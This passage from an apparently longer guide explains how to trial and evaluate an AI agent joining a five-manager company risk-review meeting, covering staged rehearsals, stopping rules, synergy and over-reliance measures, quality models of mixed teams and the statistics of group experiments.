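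Fixes also caused new problems. To protect privacy, the agent's developers stopped it from using anything it learned in private chats when it wrote to the group. Some people then found it less useful, because they could no longer give it background in confidence, as they would a good project manager. Another user told the agent to respond less. It agreed, but the user didn't know where in its memory the change was stored. This is a serious problem in a trial, because designers can't explain why the results changed if they don't know what changed in the agent. The machine in the risk review should therefore have no memory of its own between meetings, so that it changes only when someone edits its written prompt.

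Feedback from live use may also lead mostly to small repairs. *Working Through Representation* (2026) describes a three-month trial in which seven experienced users of AI agents tried a new kind of workspace for their own projects. Most of the resulting updates fixed bugs or minor usability problems. These fixes are useful, but the designer should find out earlier whether the basic idea is wrong.

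### How a trial can mislead

First impressions are a poor guide to a machine that people will work with regularly. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 teams of students work with an AI teammate in weekly sessions of about ten minutes. In nine teams it questioned quick agreement, and in the other eight it encouraged quiet members. Students rated the encouraging version as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But the teams that used it went from having a lower opinion of their teamwork than the other teams to having a higher one, a change that a one-week trial would have missed.

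It isn't clear that the encouraging agent caused the improvement. Teams that found their agent less helpful improved more, so they may have bonded over putting up with it. After the first session, the researchers also loosened the restrictions on both versions and moved the decision about when to speak from the prompt into ordinary software. A deployment error then spoiled the third session. Nixon and colleagues argue that these changes don't affect the comparison, because both versions changed at the same time. But if the early restrictions had held the encouraging version back more, loosening them would have helped it more, and this would look just like slow improvement. The researchers recommend documenting every change to an agent's prompts and settings, which would at least let readers judge such explanations.

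The participants were also students on a course, as is common. *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-3 in an undergraduate class where working with AI was one of the learning goals. Students in such a class have a reason to engage with the machine that a sales manager lacks, and the ideas they list can't make anyone's department look bad. The trial's findings about how students share ideas may well last, but its findings about the quality of GPT-3's ideas are now dated.

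### A test plan for the risk review

The designer starts at the desk, with the documents from six past monthly meetings and the risks the managers identified themselves. The machine runs ten times on each month, which makes 60 runs and up to 240 risks, few enough for one person to check in an afternoon or two. If more than 12 of the risks are wrong or outdated, the designer revises the prompt and repeats all 60 runs. Even if every risk were correct, the true failure rate could still be about one run in twenty, or higher, because the ten runs on each month repeat the same situation.

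The managers then hold rehearsals. In each one, they spend 32 minutes replaying the brainstorm and FastFocus from a past month, and the designer stages one difficulty.

| Difficulty | What the designer does | The managers pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Posts a warning about a supplier, with a genuine quotation, although a later document shows that the company has dropped it | Somebody stops it before it reaches the short list |
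| Silent machine | Posts nothing at minutes 10 and 13 | They finish on time, and nobody takes the silence to mean that the documents contain no other risks |
| Disagreement | Posts a well-documented risk that one manager has dismissed before | They discuss the evidence on both sides, and the manager who disagrees still says so |

The supplier warning tests whether the people are checking, because the software only checks that the quoted words exist and lets the warning through. The silent machine exposes an ambiguity in the script. The managers see the same empty space whether the machine found no risks or crashed. The software should display a message that distinguishes the two cases.

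The designer should tell the managers beforehand that the rehearsals use old data and that some of the machine's behaviour is staged. This will make them more alert than usual, so if they still miss the supplier warning, they will almost certainly miss one in a real meeting. For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring if they catch it.

After the rehearsals, the machine joins three real meetings. Its prompt and model stay the same throughout unless something goes wrong. Three months should be long enough for the novelty to wear off for the managers, though a year would be better. Decisions about how to measure whether the list has improved, and what to compare it with, belong to the evaluation.

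The managers should agree on a stopping rule before the first run, because a designer who has spent weeks on a prototype will always find a reason to give it another month:

- If the managers fail a rehearsal, the designer changes one thing and repeats it with a different month. If they fail the same difficulty again, the machine stays out of the meeting.
- If a false risk from the machine reaches the final list of a real meeting, or the machine reveals something that not all five managers may read, it leaves at once and the whole plan starts again from the desk.
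- If none of its risks makes the short list in three real meetings, the trial ends and the review goes back to five people.
- If none of this happens, the trial also ends, and the machine becomes a regular part of the review until its model, prompt or type of documents changes.

### When the model changes

Wang and Lu want the parts of such a system to be replaceable, so that an improvement to one part benefits everything built on it. In the risk review, swapping the model would take a minute, but the test results apply only to the old model. The designer already reruns saved lists before the company switches models, and should therefore add the 60 test cases to them. A few of the cases are also worth running the day before each meeting, in case the supplier has changed something without notice.

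Software can make such repetition easier. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for live experiments with any number of people and AI agents. A single configuration sets out who is on the team, how they communicate and what the agents may do, so another researcher can inspect the experiment or run it again. Five managers can follow the same principle without a research platform by keeping their whole set-up in one dated file.

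A better model may pass the desk test easily and still make the meeting worse. If the risks it lists are nearly always right and well written, the managers will have less reason to check them, and its rare mistakes will be more convincing. So the designer should repeat the rehearsal with the wrong answer for every new model, especially one that did better on the desk test.

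## Evaluating a team of people and machines

If the machine passes its three trial meetings, the company knows that it did no obvious harm and that at least one risk it identified made the short list. That is weak evidence that the risk review has improved. The managers might have thought of the same risk themselves, or the machine might have written a better list without them.

### What to compare the team with

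An evaluation needs three results on the same scale: the team's (*T*), the people's without the machine (*H*) and the machine's without the people (*M*). Augmentation and synergy are differences between them:

Augmentation = *T* − *H*

Synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *M*)

Here max(*H*, *M*) is the better of the two results. Suppose a company looks back on 100 risks that later occurred. The managers alone would have listed 60 of them, the machine alone 70, and the managers with the machine 66. Augmentation is 66 − 60 = +6 percentage points, and synergy is 66 − 70 = −4. A company that only compared its reviews before and after installing the machine would see the six-point gain but miss that the machine alone would have listed four more risks than the team.

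*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) splits synergy into two conditions. The team must be right more often than the person alone (human augmentation) and more often than the AI alone ("AI augmentation"). The invented team meets only the first condition.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses "synergy" to mean the gain over people alone, which is augmentation by the formulas above. It reports that individuals improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI. The invented team would have synergy by this definition, even though the machine does better alone.

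The comparison is fair only if all three lists are the same length. A machine that could list a thousand risks a month would catch nearly everything but be useless, so each list should have ten places. *H* should also come from the same five managers in the same hour. If it came from one manager working alone, part of the gain would be due to the other four managers.

With the three results in hand, the designer can look for the place where the team loses its four points. One way is to sort the 100 risks by who would have found them alone:

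| Who would have found the risk alone | Risks that occurred | On the team's list |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and machine | 45 | 43 |
| Only the managers | 15 | 13 |
| Only the machine | 25 | 8 |
| Neither | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 66 |

The big loss is in the third row, where the managers dropped 17 of the 25 risks that only the machine would have found. A better prompt wouldn't fix this, because the machine already finds those risks. The managers either don't believe them or don't have room for them.

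The table also shows that the team found 15 of the 30 risks that the machine misses, as many as the managers would have found alone. That pattern is realistic. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people gained even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, but in a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, they gained nothing on the items it got wrong. Advice in the risk review is also mostly one-way, since the managers can't ask the machine questions. The company would probably have to let them ask questions to get gains in the other rows.

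### The cost of people's time

Five managers spend an hour each in the meeting, whereas running the machine alone might take one person half an hour. On the figures above, the meeting takes ten times as much staff time and finds fewer risks, so a finance manager could reasonably propose abolishing it.

Whether that is right depends on what happens to the list afterwards. A risk on a list does the company no good until somebody carries out a plan for it. Suppose the managers carry out 80 percent of the plans for risks they chose themselves, but only 50 percent of the plans for a list that a machine hands them. The share of risks that the company both finds and acts on is then:

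| | Finds | Carries out the plan | Finds and acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Machine alone | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Managers with machine | 66% | 80% | 53% |

Synergy is now 53 − 48 = +5 points, though only the definition of success has changed. The 50 percent is a guess, and if managers carried out more than about 75 percent of the plans handed to them, the machine alone would be ahead again. The company should measure the share they carry out if it can, because the whole case for keeping people in the review may depend on it.

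Adding the machine to a meeting that takes place anyway is a smaller decision. Suppose set-up takes 60 hours, upkeep takes an hour a month, and an hour costs €100. The first year then costs €7,200 and each later year €1,200. If ten listable risks occur in a year, an improvement of six percentage points means 0.6 extra risks found. To break even, the company would have to save €12,000 per extra risk found in the first year and €2,000 in later years. Most companies would accept that, though new models add testing time and finding a risk doesn't always lead to a saving.

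### Measures besides the list

The quality of the list shows whether the team did well but rarely why. To learn why, the designer needs to measure the process, the members, and how both change over time.

**Process.** The most important measure is how the managers treat the machine's mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways in which people go wrong when they work with AI. They may accept a wrong recommendation because the system seems authoritative, reject a right one because they don't understand it, interfere where the AI already does better, or fail to step in when it meets an unfamiliar case. They may also become less vigilant after a run of accurate answers. Accepting and rejecting need separate measures:

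Over-reliance = wrong machine risks that reach the short list ÷ all wrong machine risks

Under-reliance = right machine risks that the managers throw out ÷ all right machine risks

A group that crosses out everything the machine writes has no over-reliance at all, so neither number is worth much without the other. (A right risk can also lose its place to a more important one, which isn't a mistake, so the designer should count only those that the managers crossed out as wrong.)

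Over-reliance is hard to measure in real meetings because the managers may see few mistakes. The machine posts at most 96 risks a year, so if one in twenty is wrong, they see at most about five mistakes. Mistakes planted in rehearsals give a better estimate, and the company should repeat the rehearsals even when there is no new model, because people become less vigilant over time. Checking and coordination are easier to record. The designer can count how often the IT manager reads the passage aloud before one of the machine's risks goes on the short list, and how many minutes FastFocus takes.

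**Members.** Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, sort the measures researchers use by whether they describe the human, the machine or the team. Many come from robotics and are no use in a meeting. "Fan out", for example, is the number of similar robots that one person can handle at once. Two of the human measures do carry over:

- Workload. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the load of a task along several dimensions.
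- Situation awareness, or how well people follow what is going on. Researchers commonly measure it by putting questions to people during a simulation.

For the risk review, the designer could adapt the second by asking each manager, right after the meeting, to explain the same risk from the short list in one sentence. If two managers describe different things, the group has rated two risks under one name. This check takes two minutes and catches a failure that rating the list would not reveal.

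Damacharla and colleagues recommend combining ratings with objective measures of human performance, because ratings depend on what people are able and willing to report. This applies especially to trust. A high trust score is a problem if the machine has just made three mistakes, so the designer should compare trust scores with the machine's record to see whether trust falls when it should.

The managers' own skill needs to be tested without the machine, because if they gradually stop looking for risks themselves, the team's list may stay good until the machine is unavailable. Skill at working with the machine is partly separate. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* found that it was only moderately correlated with the ability to solve problems alone, so the best solo performers were likely, but not certain, to remain the best when working with the machine. The manager who finds the most risks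 alone may therefore not be the best person to check the risks the machine finds.

*Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed* (Asiala and McCarthy, 2024) describes three ways researchers have combined team members' personality scores into one: the average, the spread, and the lowest score, on the theory that the weakest member limits the team. The choice matters just as much for satisfaction. Ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1 have the same average, 3.8, as ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, but the first group has a member who is unhappy enough that they may stop coming. With five people, the designer doesn't need to choose a method, because they can look at all five ratings.

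**Change over time.** The students who disliked their encouraging AI teammate still came to rate their teamwork more highly, so a single measurement can mislead. The managers should answer the same questions at every meeting, and the list should be short, closer to three questions than thirty, so that they keep answering for the whole year.

### A quality model for mixed teams

Designers need a way to check that their list of measures hasn't left out something important. In *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, Dell’Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026) propose a quality model, a structured list of the characteristics that make a product or system good. Software engineers have long used such models. This one has seven attributes, which break down into 16 narrower ones.

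| Attribute | What it covers | A question for the risk review |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Members know the team's structure and can identify each other | Can every manager tell which risks are the machine's? |
| Interdependence | Members depend on each other, communicate and coordinate | Do the managers build on the machine's risks or just scroll past them? |
| Competency | The team has the skills it needs, and members know each other's strengths and weaknesses | Can the managers name a kind of risk that the machine tends to miss? |
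| Purposefulness | The goal matters to people, and members know what it is | Do all five agree on what the list is for? |
| Initiative | The team's structure lets members act independently and of their own accord | Do the managers still raise risks in their own departments? |
| Normativity | Members know the team's norms and adjust to them | Does the machine keep to eight risks, and do the managers give reasons when they cross one out? |
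| Effectiveness | Users like the output, the process improves, and members learn and are satisfied | Is the list better, and do the managers still want the meeting? |

The starting point was the Team Diagnostic Survey, an established questionnaire about the strengths and weaknesses of human teams. In May 2023, 50 researchers discussed its statements in small groups and tried to apply them to four teams: people and robots in a warehouse, a viewer and a recommender system like Netflix's, a researcher and an AI assistant, and a shepherd with dogs. Fifteen of them then each answered a third of a questionnaire, so every property got five judgements.

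For eight properties, all five judges considered the property important and nobody had trouble applying it. These include clear membership, interdependence, the right size, and norms. Properties such as effort and rewards caused difficulty, because the judges couldn't say what it would mean for a machine to put in effort or receive a reward. One participant remarked that people can do their job without consulting the AI, while the AI can't do any work on its own. The shepherd and the dogs came out much better on interdependence. (That remark has aged, as machines now do a good deal of work on their own.)

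Dell'Anna and colleagues built the seven attributes from these results and then tested them in three competitions at research meetings. In total, 24 teams of two or three people each wrote two stories, one in which a human-AI team succeeded because it had some of the attributes and one in which a human-AI team failed because it lacked them. They rated how much each of the 16 narrower attributes affected the outcome on a scale from 1 to 5. Mutual dependency scored highest in the failures, at 3.96, and some of those stories were about people who relied on the AI without checking it. Autonomy scored lowest in the successes, at 2.40.

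For each attribute, at least one team thought it mattered, which the researchers take as support for the model. This support is weak because the competition rules required every story to rest on at least one attribute, and a story written to show the effect of an attribute will naturally show it. More than half of the participants also described themselves as very or extremely familiar with hybrid intelligence, the field the model comes from.

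In the competitions, participants treated effectiveness as a consequence of the other six attributes and rarely as a cause. A designer can therefore measure effectiveness and look to the other six for possible causes when it drops. The researchers suggest using the old survey's measures for effectiveness, but the other six attributes don't yet have measures of their own.

### Scores for the team or scores for its members

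Yurrita and colleagues showed the quality model to the 15 experts at their workshop. The experts objected that a score for the whole team might not be helpful, because people and agents are so unequal, and that it would be better to look at each member. Five researchers worked on both the model and the workshop, so they were reporting criticism of their own model.

Initiative illustrates the experts' worry. Suppose the managers raised sixty risks a month before the machine came and now raise forty, while the machine has started to raise more. A team score for initiative could stay level. The participants in the competitions made a related mistake, since they mostly judged autonomy by how much the AI had and hardly mentioned the people's. Dell'Anna and colleagues noticed this and urge designers to consider how much autonomy the team's structure leaves to its human members.

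Some qualities exist only at the level of the team. These include synergy, which is a difference between the team and its parts, and whether the members' skills cover the task. It makes sense to score output for the team and nearly everything else for each member. The machine can have its own row in the table, with cells left empty for measures that aren't needed, such as its satisfaction.

### Testbeds and early indicators

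Researchers often study human-machine teams in testbeds, which are simulated tasks that they can run repeatedly under controlled conditions. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025) reports that most testbeds have been used in only one or two studies. They range from flat grids to virtual reality, which makes results hard to compare. For example, researchers have studied what affects people's trust in a machine in a warehouse simulation, a shooting game, and a search-and-rescue task. Verhagen and colleagues want shared testbeds with exchangeable parts and common templates for describing studies. They also note a lack of testbeds with several people and several machines.

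*Hybrid Team Tetris* (McDowell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that has both, first presented in 2022. Each player watches machine agents play several games of Tetris and presses a key to approve good moves, and the agents learn from this approval. In the basic version, two players train two agents each, and a fifth agent learns from all four. Researchers can change the number of players and agents and how they connect. The developers warn that advances in machine intelligence can quickly make findings about one kind of technology irrelevant. This applies to their platform too, since a current language model doesn't need anyone to press a key to teach it.

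No existing testbed resembles a monthly meeting of five managers, but the company can make one from its saved documents and lists and check the team's answers against what has happened since.

A team has to run before anyone can measure how well it works together. Metzger (2026), in *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration*, looks for something that software teams could measure sooner. "Alignment" here means how well an agent's scope, possible actions, outputs and constraints match what people expect and what the project allows. Somebody can assess this by reading the agent's prompt and specification, before the agent has done anything. Metzger suggests starting from five criteria in earlier research on what people want from agents:

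- it is clear what input the agent needs;
- it is clear when it may act alone and when it must consult someone;
- its tasks and responsibilities are identifiable;
- people can easily isolate and understand its errors;
- it is clear when, how and why it should involve a person.

The machine in the risk review does well on the first three but less well on the last, because its script has no step for involving anyone. That might be fine for a program that writes eight sentences.

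Metzger's paper is a research agenda that includes testing whether alignment scores predict good collaboration. There is reason to doubt that they will predict it closely, because the agent in the student brainstorming trial exceeded its set share even though anyone reading its configuration would have approved that share. Reading the prompt can show that an instruction is missing, but only a run shows whether the machine follows the instructions it has.

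### Counting groups instead of people

Many experiments on teams report the number of people who took part, which makes the experiments look larger than they are. Members of a group follow the same talkative colleague and read the same bad suggestion from the machine, so their answers resemble each other. Seven answers from one group therefore contain less information than seven answers from people in different groups.

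Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of all the variation in the answers that comes from differences between groups. If the ICC is 0, group membership makes no difference. If it is 1, everybody in a group gives the same answer. With groups of *m* people, the loss of information is:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Suppose 42 people work in six groups of seven, with a machine in three of the groups, and the ICC for satisfaction is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8. Dividing 42 by 2.8 gives 15, so the 42 people provide about as much information as 15 people working independently. Analyzing the data as if all 42 were independent makes it more likely that chance differences will be mistaken for real ones.

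Adding more groups helps much more than making each group larger. At an ICC of 0.3, a group of any size counts for at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, independent people. The same 42 people in 14 groups of three would count for about 26, though the experiment would then be about groups of three.

When each group produces a single result together, such as a list of risks, an experiment with six groups has only six observations. There are 20 ways to pick which three groups get the machine. Even if all three groups with the machine beat all three without it, a split that clean in either direction would come up by chance in 2 of the 20, or 10 percent of the time. This design therefore can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold, no matter how good the machine is.

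Six groups are better used if each works both with and without the machine, as in the student trial, because each group can then be compared with itself. The sample size is still the number of groups. All the groups typically share one model and one prompt, so with a hundred groups we would learn a lot about that prompt but rather little about machine teammates in general.

### Five kinds of team under one name

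Even a well-run experiment may be about a different sort of team. Hughes and Habli searched for experiments whose titles or keywords mention human-AI teams and found 53 papers with 54 studies. They classified each by its kind of interdependence, whether members' roles were interchangeable, who led, and how members communicated. Five combinations turned up at least three times:

| Type | Members | How they work | Studies | Example |
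|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | They take turns in different roles, and one of them, normally the person, is in charge | 18 | Estimating house prices |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All work at once in different roles and share the lead | 11 | Aerial photography with a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | They go back and forth in different roles, and neither can finish without the other | 6 | A cooking game in which each can do only some of the steps |
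| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | They go back and forth in the same role and share the lead | 4 | Scoring goals together in a video game |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All work at once in the same role and share the lead | 3 | Answering quiz questions as a group |

In 34 of the papers, the team was one person and one AI, and the most typical experiment had the pair play a game. The other 12 papers had rarer combinations.

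The risk review fits none of the five types. Gathering risks is closest to group equanimity, the smallest type, because everyone writes on the same page and could in principle write any of the risks. But the finance manager leads the review, whereas members of group equanimity teams shared the lead. None of the 54 studies combines a single leader with free communication among all members, which is how many ordinary meetings work. Only two studies have more than one person in a lasting type of team. No study has pooled interdependence, so none covers a machine that takes part in something like StrawPoll.

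Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over between very different types of human-AI team, because an experiment on sharing the lead in a video game doesn't help someone whose AI only gives advice. They also wonder whether the term "human-AI team" is used too broadly. If it requires an AI that has unique abilities and that people see as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies wouldn't qualify.

They inferred this from how the teams differ and didn't compare the studies' results, so some findings may still apply to other kinds of team. One author did all the classifying, using categories from research on human teams that didn't always suit machines. Findings about how one person treats one piece of advice probably hold fairly widely, because a manager reading the machine's warning is in much the same position as anyone reading a program's recommendation. Findings about coordination, leadership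 and trust within a group probably don't. Results also depend on who is in the team. In research that Asiala and McCarthy review, teams of professionals did better when all their members were conscientious, but teams of students did not.

To make comparison easier, Hughes and Habli offer a checklist of twelve questions for anyone reporting a study. A designer can fill it in too, and then look for experiments with similar answers:

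| Question | The risk review |
|---|---|
| How many people and AI systems? | Five managers, one machine |
| What field? | Management of a company |
| What goal? | A short list of risks, each with an owner |
| What do the people do? | Raise, shorten, rate and discuss risks, and assign owners |
| What does the AI do? | Raises up to eight risks and drafts the record |
| How do they interact? | Through a shared page |
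| Which interdependence? | Between pooled and intensive while gathering risks |
| Which roles? | Nearly interchangeable while gathering risks, different afterwards |
| Who leads? | The finance manager |
| How does communication flow? | Freely among the managers; the machine only writes on the page |
| Does location matter? | Yes, the managers sit in one room |
| How long does the team last? | Indefinitely, an hour a month |

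Among the experiments on the earlier design steps, the one with the baseball fans has the most similar answers, though its groups met online and had no real leader. The Procter & Gamble experiment, in which pairs worked together for a day, is good evidence about ideas but not about meetings.

### An evaluation plan for the risk review

The company can't evaluate the team by waiting to see which risks occur. To have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 66 and 60 percent, it would need about 1,000 risks that occurred with the machine in the meeting and another 1,000 without it. At ten a year, collecting them would take two centuries. The plan therefore relies on faster measures and uses actual events as additional evidence.

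After the three trial meetings, the evaluation runs for twelve months. The designer groups the months into six pairs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which month's meeting includes the machine. In the other month, the managers work alone. Six pairs is the smallest number that can give a clear answer. If the machine made no difference, the probability that the meeting with it would come out ahead in all six pairs, or behind in all six, would be 2 in 64, or about 3 percent. With five pairs, it would be about 6 percent.

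| What to measure | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the list | Two outsiders compare the new risks on the two short lists in each pair, without knowing which meeting had the machine | Every two months |
| The machine alone | The software saves the machine's own list of ten before each meeting, and nobody opens it until the outsiders have judged the meeting's list | Every month |
| Reliance | The designer counts wrong machine risks on the short list and right ones that the managers crossed out, and plants new mistakes in a rehearsal | Every month; rehearsal every six months |
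| Members | Each manager rates the effort, confidence in the list and willingness to continue | Every meeting |
| Plans | The finance manager counts how many plans the owners carried out | Every three months |
| Cost | Everyone involved records the hours spent on the machine | Every month |
| Events | The designer checks which risks occurred and whether they were on a list | After a year |

The outsiders might be the company's auditor and a retired manager. The insurer would know a lot about risks but might raise the premium. Before showing anyone the lists, the designer removes the document names from the machine's risks, because the names would reveal which risks came from the machine.

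Only new risks count, because each meeting starts from the previous month's list and the machine's earlier ideas would otherwise be counted in months without it. Some influence will still carry over, since managers who read a good warning about a supplier contract in May will look at contracts differently in June. This makes the machine look less useful than it is, so a small difference in its favour should be interpreted somewhat generously.

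The months without the machine also test the managers' skills. If the lists they write alone get worse over the year, or are worse than the six they wrote before they had the machine, they may have come to depend on it. Keeping a few such months after the evaluation would be sensible.

If the supplier replaces the model halfway through the year, the company will have two evaluations, each too short. A participant in the study by Dell'Anna and colleagues asked whether an updated algorithm counts as a change in the team's membership, and for this purpose it does. The company should keep the old model until December if the supplier allows it, and otherwise switch to the new one between pairs and note the date.

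The managers agree on the rules before the first coin toss:

- The machine stays if the outsiders prefer the list from its meeting in at least five of the six pairs and no manager has become clearly less willing to continue. A useless machine would pass the test on the lists by luck about 11 percent of the time, which is acceptable for a cheap program that the company can switch off.
- If the outsiders prefer its list in three or four pairs, the company looks at the cost and at whether the machine raised any risk that nobody else would have. One boiler could justify a year of mediocre suggestions.
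- If they prefer it in two or fewer, the review goes back to five people.
- If the machine's own list beats the meeting's list in most months, the managers look at which of its risks they left out and why. They may be choosing badly, in which case the designer can test the machine as a help with shortening the list. They may also have had good reasons that appear in no document, and then the outsiders need to hear them.
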